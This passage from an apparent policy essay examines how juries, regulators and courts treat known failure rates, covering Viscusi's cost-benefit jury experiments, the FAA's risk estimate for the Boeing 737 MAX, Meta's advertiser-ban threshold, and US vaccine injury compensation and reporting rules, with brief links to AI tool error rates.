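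Viscusi recalculates the benefit using $7 million per life and gets $77 per car, far more than the $8.59 cost. This mixes year-2000 dollars with figures from the 1970s. In 1973 prices the benefit is closer to $20, which is still more than twice the cost. So GM made a poor decision even by the standards of cost-benefit analysis. The jury could have punished it for undervaluing its customers' lives without objecting to the practice of weighing costs against benefits.

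An earlier GM case is harder to explain this way. In 1993 a Georgia jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages over a fire in a GM pickup truck, but an appeal court later set the award aside. Jurors interviewed by a reporter kept saying of GM that "they knew". The overall record of GM's trucks was only slightly worse than that of Ford's, with 1.51 deaths per 10,000 crashes compared with 1.45. The evidence that GM had studied the risk stood out more.

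### Viscusi's experiments

These cases can't show whether the analysis itself angers jurors, because every company that wrote one had also sold a car that burned or broke. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tried to separate the effect of the analysis from that of the defect by giving 489 people eligible for jury service different versions of the same car accident. The company could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a better electrical system, or $4 million per life and $400 per car. It didn't, and a court ordered it to pay each victim's family $800,000 in compensation. Participants said whether they would add punitive damages and how much.

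In one version, the company did no analysis and thought there might be some risk, but not a significant one. In another, it compared the cost of the change with the lives at stake, valuing each life at the $800,000 that courts awarded. In a third, it used NHTSA's figure at the time, $3 million. The change looked too expensive with either figure.

*Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002) describes a follow-up with 206 people. In one scenario, a staff engineer wrote an analysis that the company never used. In the other, jurors learned that similar analyses had led to stronger doors and other improvements, and that the company had chosen design changes that might save more lives at less cost.

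| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 per life | about the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million per life | no lower | $10 million |
| Analysis written but never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis with an explanation of its benefits | 76% | $1 million |

The company that placed the highest value on life received the largest penalty, even though it had followed the government's method. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of people to adjust from a number they have just seen. A juror who wants to tell the company that it put too low a value on life has to name a higher figure. The median award was 4.4 times the company's figure when the company used $800,000 and 3.3 times when it used $3 million.

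Explaining the purpose of the analysis brought the median award back to $1 million, the same as for a company that had done no analysis. But three-quarters of participants still wanted to punish the company.

Viscusi thinks hindsight is part of the problem. At trial, jurors weigh an $11 part against a person's death, while the company had to weigh the cost of millions of parts against a small probability of death. He quotes the American judge Frank Easterbrook on a passenger who was injured when someone pressed an escalator's stop button. The jury could see the injured passenger, but not the people who would be hurt if the button were harder to find.

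### Bias or a different idea of blame

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepts the results but doubts that hindsight bias explains them. Hindsight bias means overestimating how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Every participant in Viscusi's experiment knew about the accident, so this knowledge can't account for the differences between the groups. Viscusi also didn't show that people who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun suggests that some of the results may reflect a conflict between the values behind risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice and blame.

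The experiment's design partly supports this reading, because the versions differed in what the company knew as well as in whether it had done a calculation. The company without an analysis believed that the risk was small, whereas the others had worked out how many people would die. That kind of knowledge is part of California's test for punitive damages, so a juror who punishes the better-informed company more may be applying the law. It's harder to defend a larger award against the company that valued lives at $3 million than against the one that used $800,000, and anchoring explains it better, because both companies knew the same facts and made the same choice.

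Simons, whose tunnel builder example appears in the previous section, argues that a cost-benefit analysis is not in itself proof of guilt. If he is right, that is a reason to instruct jurors differently or to take the decision away from them. Viscusi favours giving judges a larger role. In Viscusi (2000), *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, a sample of state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than participants eligible for jury service. MacCoun replies that other studies have found hindsight bias in judges too, and that discussion within a jury may reduce it.

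Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, makes a more basic objection to an earlier experiment about a railway accident that Viscusi ran with the psychologist Reid Hastie. Lempert argues that punitive damages exist mainly to punish immoral conduct, so showing that juries manage risk badly doesn't show that they punish badly. He also points out that the participants never deliberated and that Exxon helped fund the work while appealing a $5 billion punitive award. But he vouches for Hastie's integrity and thinks the research should be judged on its merits.

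*Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (Vidmar, 2004) examines a larger group of punitive damages experiments by Viscusi, Hastie and others, most of them funded by Exxon. The simulated trials were very short, gave information that favoured the plaintiff, and left out things a real defendant would offer, such as its own proposal for damages. Real punitive awards are also rare. Florida's state courts averaged about 23 a year between 1989 and 1998, and about 7 percent of those, or fewer than two a year, were in product cases. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what offends people about a corporate risk analysis than of how much a company should expect to pay for writing one.

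### When an error rate helps the defendant

A known error rate can also make a defendant look less blameworthy. Bernstein and colleagues tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (NEJM AI, 2025). Mock jurors read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed (652 participants) or cancer (682 participants) on a scan. In some versions, the radiologist had used an AI tool that either missed the problem too or flagged it. Telling some participants how often the tool was wrong lowered the radiologist's perceived liability.

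The rate helps because it makes the doctor's decision easier to understand. If half of a tool's alarms are false, a radiologist who sees nothing wrong on a flagged scan has a good reason to dismiss the alarm. If the tool misses only 1 problem in every 100 scans it clears, a radiologist who agrees with it has a good reason to feel confident. In both cases, the rate shows that a careful doctor could have made the same mistake.

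The same error rate means something different when the defendant made the product. A radiologist can't retrain the tool and must decide about one patient with whatever tool the hospital has bought. The manufacturer can improve the tool, delay its release or sell it only for easier tasks, and it earns money from every sale. The error rate therefore looks like something the radiologist has to work with but the manufacturer chose, even if no better tool could have been built.

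Participants in the two experiments also answered different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive. Those in the radiology experiment judged whether a doctor had met the duty of care, while Viscusi's were told that a court had already awarded compensation and decided only on punishment. The companies in his scenarios, unlike the radiologist, had also put a price on human life. A manufacturer that disclosed an error rate without putting a price on life might fare better than Ford or GM did, but neither experiment tested that.

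### The incentive to measure

If jurors react this way, a hospital has good reason to ask for an AI tool's error rate, because the figure may protect its doctors, but the manufacturer has reason not to write one down. Viscusi believes that car companies have learned not to write down such estimates. In 2014 GM began recalling millions of cars, many of them for an ignition switch defect that had caused at least 13 deaths. The 315-page report of GM's internal investigation mentioned no studies of the switch's risks. GM had told its staff to avoid the word "defect", and managers used the term "GM nod" for agreeing in a meeting to do something that nobody intended to do.

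This evidence is circumstantial. GM could have had a poor safety culture for many other reasons, and a company may still weigh costs against lives without keeping a record. The experiments also suggest that doing no analysis protects a company only partly, since it reduced the size of the award but 85 percent of participants still favoured punishment. A company that never looks for a danger also loses the chance to fix it before anyone sues, and failure-to-warn law holds manufacturers to an expert's knowledge whether or not they investigate. The temptation to avoid a study is strongest when managers suspect that it will find a real risk and a fix they don't want to pay for.

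Viscusi proposes a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that follow set rules. If a company analysed a safety measure using the government's methods and value of life, and the measure failed the cost-benefit test, the company could show the analysis to a jury but the plaintiff could not introduce it. If the measure passed and the company still left it out, the analysis would have no protection. This would reward companies for measuring risks and acting on the results.

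However, the protection would be only as good as the official figures. If Schwartz is right that the $200,000 came from NHTSA, a safe harbour in 1973 could have covered the Pinto memo, including its most serious error. Chatbots have no agreed official method, so a developer could choose the test questions and the definition of harm that gave the most convenient answer. A safe harbour for AI would have to settle both first.

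### Meta's threshold for banning advertisers

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that raise a similar problem. According to the documents, Meta banned a suspected fraudulent advertiser only if its automated systems rated fraud at least 95 percent certain. Meta charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold higher prices to discourage them. It had estimated internally that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. The documents also described a limit on the team vetting suspicious advertisers, which could not take action that would cost more than 0.15 percent of revenue.

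Suppose 1,000 advertisers each have an accurately estimated 90 percent chance of being fraudulent. Banning them all would remove about 900 fraudsters and 100 honest businesses. A 95 percent threshold for bans would leave all of them in place, so whoever sets the threshold is also deciding how much fraud to accept. Unlike a weak fuel tank, the fraud is a crime committed by someone else, but Meta decides whether to keep selling the advertising.

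Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective and distorted picture of the company's approach. He called the 10 percent estimate rough and said it included many legitimate advertisements. He denied that the 0.15 percent figure was a hard limit, and said users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent over 18 months.

Meta can reasonably argue that it should be very certain before banning an advertiser, because a wrongful ban can ruin a small business. That argument would justify a strict threshold, but not a limit based on lost revenue. It could also be hard to make to a jury, which would see the people who lost their savings but not the honest advertisers whom a lower threshold would have banned.

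## Airliners: a failure limit fixed in advance, and the Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike Meta, which chose its own threshold for acting on suspected fraud and kept it private, aircraft makers must meet limits published by a regulator. They must show that a new design meets those limits before it carries passengers. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

### Severity classes and their limits

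Under the FAA's guidance for large airliners, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), manufacturers sort possible failures by severity. Each severity class has a maximum average probability per flight hour.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
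| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or an overloaded crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The FAA also defines the catastrophic limit in words: the failure should not be expected to happen even once in the combined lives of all aircraft of that type. Suppose 4,800 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 432 million hours. A failure exactly at the limit would then have about a one in three chance of happening at least once, and an airliner has many systems that could fail.

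Another rule is that, apart from a few narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. In Helmreich and Pritchard's terms, the rule limits modal risk as well as probability.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators were preparing to certify Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. It proved impractical to check that all the dangerous failures on an aircraft together stayed below that total, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the total, or one per billion flight hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

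Every step was a rough judgement. An aircraft with 200 possible catastrophic failures could meet the limit for each and still exceed the intended total. The FAA says the numbers are not targets for accident rates, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe. The FAA's testimony *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) reports one passenger death in over 90 million US airline flights in the previous ten years. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to that record, so the limit alone doesn't explain it.

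### Showing compliance without observing failures

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so no test programme could measure such a rate. Manufacturers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts. Suppose a component fails once in a million flight hours, and its backup has an undetected fault one-thousandth of the time. The chance of losing both is one in a million times one in a thousand, or one in a billion per flight hour.

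The multiplication works only if the two failures are independent. If the components share a power supply, one fault can disable both. The FAA therefore treats the failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It also doesn't accept a good calculation alone if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

Software doesn't fit this method because, as Khlaaf pointed out, its failures aren't random. Complex software also has too many possible states for anyone to test them all. The FAA therefore looks at how developers built it, and asks for a more rigorous process when a malfunction would do more harm. Developers have to write down what the software must do, check that those requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The main industry standard for this work is DO-178, but following it doesn't produce a measured probability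 of failure.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that regulators should set numerical limits for AI on the aviation model. It reports that no recorded commercial crash has been blamed on a failure of software certified under DO-178. That record depends on what counts as a software failure, because software can work as specified and still bring down an aircraft if the specification is wrong.

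The FAA doesn't quantify pilot error either, because it considers this unfeasible. If pilots can recognise a failure and the response wouldn't overload them, the manufacturer may assume they will respond correctly. This assumption can move a failure into a less severe class, with a looser limit.

### The first crash and the estimate of 15 more

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and flight control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had not told pilots that it existed. On November 7, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond when the aircraft's trim, which helps hold the nose up or down, moves without their command.

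In early December, FAA engineers estimated what would happen over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. The 2025 draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* sets out the core of the method:

expected crashes = F × U × N × T × C

F is the number of triggering failures per flight hour, U is the hours each aircraft flies per day, N is the number of aircraft, T is the number of days, and C is the probability that the failure ends in a crash. Multiplying the result by the number of people on board and the proportion of them likely to die gives the expected deaths.

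For the MAX, the triggering failure was a sensor that read too high. The FAA assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and, as part of C, that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. It estimated just over 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The report spreads the crashes over 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45. Both could be right, because if Boeing built the aircraft over 15 years and airlines retired each one after 30, the fleet would be in service for 45 years.

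The result is proportional to each factor, so if 1 crew in 10 failed to respond, the same calculation would give about 150 crashes. The FAA had little basis for confidence in its figure of 1 in 100. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance expects pilots to react to this kind of problem within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

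### Why the aircraft kept flying

The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, so it accepted the risk only for the months until then. It did not plan to accept 15 crashes, and that headline figure, like the Pinto memo's, is easy to misread.

The estimate equals about one crash for every 9,400 years of service by a single aircraft. If about 400 aircraft flew for the eight months until July, the chance of a crash would be about 3 percent. The expected loss would be about five deaths, which averages a roughly 97 percent chance of none and a 3 percent chance of nearly 200. At $9.1 million per life, the federal figure that Viscusi cites, that is about $120,000 per aircraft, almost certainly less than it costs to leave an airliner idle for eight months. Keeping the MAX in service could therefore pass the Hand formula on the FAA's numbers.

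The time assumption was also optimistic. In late November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the fix might take about six weeks. When the committee published its report 22 months later, the FAA still hadn't cleared the MAX to return to service. Boeing added nearly 150 aircraft to the fleet between the first crash and the second.

That second crash came on March 10, 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX went down six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the model three days later, when the fleet had reached 387 aircraft. If the FAA's December estimate had been right, the chance of a crash in the 14 weeks after it would have been about 1 percent. A second crash in such similar circumstances made the estimate very hard to believe, though one unlikely event doesn't prove a forecast wrong. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was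 Risky but Allowed Flights* gives an unofficial estimate of about two catastrophic accidents per million MAX flights, compared with one per 10 million for the previous 737 model.

### What the committee and the FAA said

The committee's staff accused Boeing and the FAA of gambling with public safety. They thought the FAA had badly overestimated how many pilots would cope, and that there could have been many more than 15 future crashes. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said he knew of no other certified airliner with such an analysis, and that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents. The comparison suggests that the MAX estimate was unusually high, but also that the FAA had seen forecasts of several fatal crashes before.

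Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after both crashes, told the committee in December 2019 that no number of accidents was acceptable. According to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019), he defended the decision not to ground the MAX by saying the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough. He also testified that the FAA hadn't known the root cause of the first crash when it made the estimate. His later written answers undercut this defence. In them he said that after the crash the FAA knew a faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down, and that by the time it issued the directive it had decided the design had to change.

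Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, agreed that the agency had decided those changes could wait. "Pilots are part of the system," he told the committee's staff. He said he didn't know the details of the estimate but believed his colleagues had used the method properly. The FAA declined to tell the committee who else had known about the estimate, so it is hard to tell whether senior officials weighed it and accepted the risk or never considered it.

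In 2022, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, identified gaps in the method and recommended improvements. But in 2018 the FAA needed both better calculations and better evidence about how pilots would react.

### Before approval and after a defect

The FAA applies a much stricter standard to a new design than to an aircraft already in service. Before approval, the manufacturer has to show that each catastrophic failure has a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. If a defect is found later, the FAA has to decide whether it needs fixing and, if so, how long passengers can fly with it before it is fixed.

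For airliners that carry 150 people or more, the 2025 draft handbook uses a guideline of three expected deaths over the fleet's remaining life to decide whether a defect is a safety issue. It also uses a guideline of a 1 in 10 million chance of death per flight hour for each person on board. While a fix is under way, the FAA should consider urgent action if that chance rises above 1 in a million, and the aircraft should not carry passengers if it rises above 1 in 100,000. For a crash that kills everyone on board, a 1 in 100,000 chance is 10,000 times the design limit.

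Some leniency is reasonable for aircraft already in service. Grounding a fleet strands travellers and a rushed repair can introduce new faults, whereas a manufacturer can change a design on paper fairly cheaply. Passengers are also supposed to be exposed to the added risk only briefly. Most chatbots have never had to meet a numerical limit before release, so their developers face only the question of how much failure to tolerate after release, while they work on improvements.

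The answer depends heavily on whether the FAA looks at the risk to one passenger or to the whole fleet. If each MAX flew 3,000 hours a year, the December estimate works out to about 36 crashes per billion flight hours, 36 times the design limit for a single type of failure. The average passenger's risk would still have been about 1 in 28 million per flight hour, well within the draft's guideline. But the 2,900 expected deaths were nearly 1,000 times the guideline for the fleet. Even the five deaths expected before July 2019 would exceed the draft's guideline for the repair period, which is three deaths, or one if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident. The FAA may have used different guidelines in 2018, and even the current draft doesn't require it to act on them.

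The FAA also treats uncertainty differently at the two stages. Before approval, manufacturers must err on the side of safety when data are uncertain. After a defect appears, engineers are to use their best estimate under the draft and not inflate the risk, so that the agency doesn't divert resources from more serious problems. This makes an unsupported assumption about pilots more dangerous. Boeing had designed MCAS on the assumption that pilots would correct its failures, and the FAA then assumed that 99 crews in 100 would do so when it estimated the risk of letting the MAX keep flying.

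Under the draft, engineers should also not use these later estimates to judge whether the original approval was valid. An aircraft can therefore prove far more dangerous than the design limit allows even if no one broke the approval rules. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA each reviewed the certification of MCAS and concluded that it had complied with the rules.

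## Vaccines and medical devices: known injuries with their own rules

The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying because it expected Boeing to remove the danger within months. Some medical products, however, injure a small, fairly steady share of the people who use them, and nobody can prevent this without losing much of the benefit. Courts and legislators have made separate rules for these injuries. Some determine who pays, and others determine whether anyone has to report each injury individually.

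### A vaccine that paralysed eight people a year

The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus. Very occasionally the virus regains its strength and paralyses the child who swallowed it, or someone who catches it from the child. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put the risk at about one case per 2.4 million doses. At that rate, the roughly 20 million doses Americans used each year in the early 1990s would cause about eight cases a year.

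Polio paralysed more than 21,000 Americans in 1952. Natural polio stopped spreading in the United States after 1979, and from then on the vaccine caused nearly all the cases caught there. Health officials knew how often this happened, published the rate and kept recommending the vaccine, because travellers could bring the disease back if vaccination lapsed.

### Comment k

The 1965 Restatement endorsed strict liability for defective products but made an exception for "unavoidably unsafe" products, which nobody can make safe for their intended use with current knowledge. The main example in comment k, the note to section 402A that sets out this exception, is the Pasteur rabies vaccine (text reproduced in LSU Law's *§ 402A. Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm*, 2002). The vaccine quite often did serious damage, but selling it was justified because rabies leads to a dreadful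 death.

Such a product isn't defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives a proper warning. The seller then isn't strictly liable for what the comment calls "a known but apparently reasonable risk". This is close to a legal definition of an accepted failure rate where the victim bears the loss.

Courts disagreed about how much the comment protects. Bexis (2011), writing on a blog for defence lawyers, reads it as ruling out design-defect claims against prescription products, leaving only claims about mistakes in preparation or warnings. The Ohio Supreme Court's *White v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc* (1988) requires courts to decide case by case whether a product is unavoidably unsafe. The difference matters for polio because another vaccine uses killed virus and can't cause the disease. That alternative is irrelevant on Bexis's reading, but under *White* a jury could consider whether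 the oral vaccine's risk was unavoidable.

Comment k deals only with strict liability, so a careless manufacturer could still be held liable. In the case that led to the Idaho Supreme Court's *Toner v. Lederle Laboratories* (1987), a jury found that Lederle's vaccine had paralysed a boy. The jury rejected the strict liability claim but found Lederle negligent. In *Generic Product Risks*, Page goes further and argues for strict liability even when the danger comes from a product's design or nature. He finds comment k too ambiguous to settle the question.

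### The bargain of 1986

In the 1980s, lawsuits threatened the supply of vaccines in the United States. Parents blamed the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP) for their children's disabilities. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), DTP manufacturers faced nine product liability suits between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales, and when it had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine. Losing the vaccine altogether could have caused many deaths, since whooping cough had killed about 4,000 Americans a year before vaccination and about 12 a year once vaccination was common.

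The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 moved most vaccine injury claims out of the ordinary courts. An injured person files a petition against the federal government rather than the manufacturer, and an official called a special master decides it, much as a judge would. The petitioner does not have to show that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless.

The Vaccine Injury Table pairs each vaccine with its known injuries and the time within which the first symptoms must appear. For the oral polio vaccine, it lists paralytic polio within 30 days in a person with a normal immune system. Someone whose injury fits the table doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it, and so avoids the problem of proof that Bertha's tunnel workers faced. The government must pay unless it can prove another cause. People with other injuries can also claim, but they have to prove causation.

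A levy on vaccines pays for the awards. It is $0.75 a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). At the oral polio vaccine's injury rate, $0.75 a dose would raise $1.8 million for every expected case of paralysis. Awards cover medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering. The estate of someone who dies receives $250,000. The programme also pays reasonable lawyers' fees, even for most claims that fail.

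In return, people who accept an award give up their right to sue. The Act protects manufacturers from punitive damages if they follow the rules, and from claims over "unavoidable" side effects. This is close to the workers' compensation model that Wentworth recommends. In CIDRAP's *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation*, Dorit Reiss, an American law professor, adds that people who get vaccinated also protect those around them, so it is fair for the public to share the cost when a vaccine injures someone.

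### Bruesewitz v. Wyeth

Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within 24 hours of a DTP vaccination in April 1992, when she was about six months old. She had more than 100 in the following month and remained disabled. A special master rejected her parents' petition, so they used their right to sue and argued that Lederle, by then owned by Wyeth, had designed the vaccine badly.

The case depended on how the court read one sentence of the Act, which bars claims over side effects that "were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and came with proper warnings. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for six judges, held that this sentence takes the vaccine's design as given. A manufacturer could always avoid a side effect by selling a different vaccine without the harmful ingredient, so the word "unavoidable" would have no effect if plaintiffs could propose other designs. The sentence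 also mentions preparation and warnings, two of the three standard kinds of product defect, but not design. The court therefore barred all design-defect claims over vaccine side effects, including those that allege negligence.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. She argued that a side effect is avoidable only if a feasible design would eliminate it without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. She would have required the manufacturer to show in each case that no such design existed. Removing the virus or bacteria would not count, because the harmless vaccine that resulted would be useless. Scalia objected that nobody could say how much extra cost or lost effectiveness would be too much. But courts routinely answer that question for cars under the risk-utility test, so his objection is stronger as a doubt about whether juries can judge vaccines.

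Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with Scalia, gave a practical reason for that doubt. Claimants who won awards had accepted them 99.8 percent of the time, so the people who went on to sue were mostly those whose claims had failed. Juries would have been reconsidering cases in which experts had already found that the vaccine wasn't to blame.

### Weaker pressure to redesign

Sotomayor warned of a "regulatory vacuum". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses a vaccine if it is safe and effective, without considering whether a better one is possible, and no federal law requires manufacturers to keep improving their designs. The majority replied that the Act directs health officials to promote safer vaccines and that the FDA can revoke the licence of an unsafe one.

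The history of polio vaccination gives each side some support. A killed-virus vaccine had existed since 1955, and the FDA licensed a stronger version in 1987. American children still mostly received the oral vaccine until 1997, when the CDC began moving them to the killed-virus vaccine, the only one they have received since 2000. Health officials made the change without a court order, as the majority would have expected. But the oral vaccine paralysed about eight people a year, or about 80 between 1987 and 1997. Officials had reasons to wait. The oral vaccine was cheaper, needed no injection and better protected a child's contacts, and polio was still circulating in Latin America until 1991. It is hard to know whether manufacturers facing design claims would have pushed for the change sooner or stopped making polio vaccine.

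The levy itself once gave manufacturers a small incentive to reduce injuries. Congress originally set it at $4.56 for a dose of DTP and 29 cents for a dose of polio vaccine, so manufacturers paid more for vaccines whose injuries were expected to cost more. At one case per 2.4 million doses, the polio levy raised about $700,000 per case, close to the programme's average award for much of the 1990s. In 1997 Congress switched to the flat $0.75 for each disease, so a manufacturer that halves its vaccine's injury rate now pays the same levy. Returning to rates based on risk would restore some of the pressure to reduce injuries without involving juries.

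### Slow decisions and low caps

The Act gives special masters 240 days to decide a petition. HRSA, the federal agency that reviews petitioners' medical records, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that the average is two to three years. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) cites a 2014 government audit that found a longer average of five and a half years for petitions filed since 1999, or three and a half without the large batch of autism claims. The law allows only eight special masters, and in September 2025 they had more than 3,400 petitions pending, an average of more than 400 each.

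The $250,000 death award hasn't changed since 1986, although prices have roughly tripled. It was low even in 1986, when the $200,000 that the Pinto memo put on a life in 1973 was worth nearly $500,000. Congress has also kept a $250,000 cap on pain and suffering. A shortage of money can't be the reason Congress hasn't raised these amounts. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), by the American health policy research group KFF, reports that the fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025. It earned $169 million in interest that year, more than the $143 million that petitioners received.

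Defenders of the programme compare it with the courts, where most of the parents who sued in the 1980s lost. Special masters have awarded compensation in about half of the petitions decided since 1988, and in 77 percent of those decided between 2016 and 2025. Lawsuits are also slow. The Bruesewitz family sued in October 2005 and lost in the Supreme Court in February 2011.

HRSA's figures for 2006 to 2024 work out to about two compensated petitions per million doses distributed. This ratio doesn't measure how often vaccines cause injury, because about 60 percent of awards come from settlements in which the government didn't conclude that the vaccine was the cause, and some injured people never file. Three-quarters of the compensated petitions concerned flu vaccine. KFF links the recent growth in claims to shoulder injuries, which were added to the Vaccine Injury Table in 2017 and can result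 from the injection itself, whatever the vaccine.

### The programme in 2026

Some claimants now treat the programme as a step on the way to court. Anyone whose petition is still undecided after 240 days can withdraw it and sue. Hundreds of people have sued Merck over Gardasil, its human papillomavirus vaccine. One lawyer started and then withdrew about 320 petitions. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that people who miss the programme's filing deadline can't sue.

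Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, wants to overhaul the programme. KFF Health News quotes his complaint that it protects drug companies from some liability "no matter how negligent they are". He is partly right. The Act doesn't protect a manufacturer that prepares a vaccine badly or commits fraud, but since Bruesewitz a manufacturer owes no damages for side effects caused by its negligent design of a vaccine.

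Kennedy has also argued for covering more conditions, including autism, which no credible evidence links to vaccination. The table can presume causation because it is based on evidence about which injuries vaccines cause. If it listed a common condition that vaccines don't cause, the programme would pay for many cases unrelated to vaccination. KFF Health News notes that care for one seriously disabled child can cost millions. At $2 million each, about 2,300 awards would empty the fund.

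Kennedy's handling of the overhaul has also drawn criticism. The Charlotte Post (2026) reported that his department gave a contract, now worth $410,000, to the law firm of Andrew Downing, who represents vaccine claimants. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers called the effort a "dangerous backroom overhaul".

A bipartisan bill that Reiss supports would add special masters, raise the caps and give people five years to file instead of three. It would also cover COVID-19 vaccines, which fall under a separate and much less generous programme for emergency products. By June 2026 that programme had denied 7,855 claims and found 149 eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

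*HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a plan that Kennedy's department announced on October 8, 2026. The plan includes a new clinic, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected injuries. In *RFK Jr.’s Next Move*, Offit (2026) rejects Kennedy's claim that officials have dismissed vaccine injuries. He points out that researchers have repeatedly found rare ones, such as the bowel blockages they traced to a rotavirus vaccine in 2001.

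### Expected and unexpected reactions

Paying for reports makes sense only if each one adds information, and drug regulators have long assumed that reports of new problems add the most. Regulators call a reaction "expected" if the product's official information already lists it. Under FDA rules, a manufacturer has 15 days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Other reactions can wait for a periodic report, due quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that.

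A reaction also counts as unexpected if it is more severe than the one listed on the label. If the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is unexpected and the 15-day limit applies. Without this rule, a much more serious injury could count as expected because the label listed a milder one.

The reasoning is that the first report of an unknown injury may reveal a new danger, while another report of a known one mostly adds to a count. But not all regulators accept this. For medicines already on sale, the European Union requires manufacturers to report every serious suspected reaction within 15 days, expected or not. American vaccine law specifically requires doctors to report the known injuries listed on the injury table to a national database that anyone can search.

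Classifying a reaction as "expected" also doesn't mean it is acceptable. When a manufacturer adds a reaction to an American drug label, later cases of the same severity no longer need urgent reports. The warning helps patients, but it also makes the injury less visible to the regulator from day to day.

### Trend reporting for medical devices in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 exempts some known injuries from individual reporting. Article 87 requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. The article exempts expected side-effects if the manufacturer has clearly documented them in the product information, has quantified them in the technical documentation, and monitors them under Article 88.

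Article 88 requires a trend report when there is a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of these side-effects above what the manufacturer had foreseen. The rise must also be able to significantly change the balance between the device's risks and benefits. The manufacturer chooses the statistical method and observation period and sets them out in its surveillance plan. National authorities can make their own assessment and order the manufacturer to act.

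The exemption changes how manufacturers report undesirable side-effects, but the regulation still classes them as "incidents". This distinction between how a harm is reported and whether it counts as an incident matters for any definition of an AI incident. EU guidance limits side-effects to unwanted effects on the body from normal use, such as a skin reaction to a sensor's adhesive, and excludes malfunctions. A manufacturer whose pump stops once in 10,000 treatments therefore can't use this exemption just because it has recorded the rate. To report such failures in summary form, it would need the authorities' agreement under a separate rule for common and well-documented incidents.

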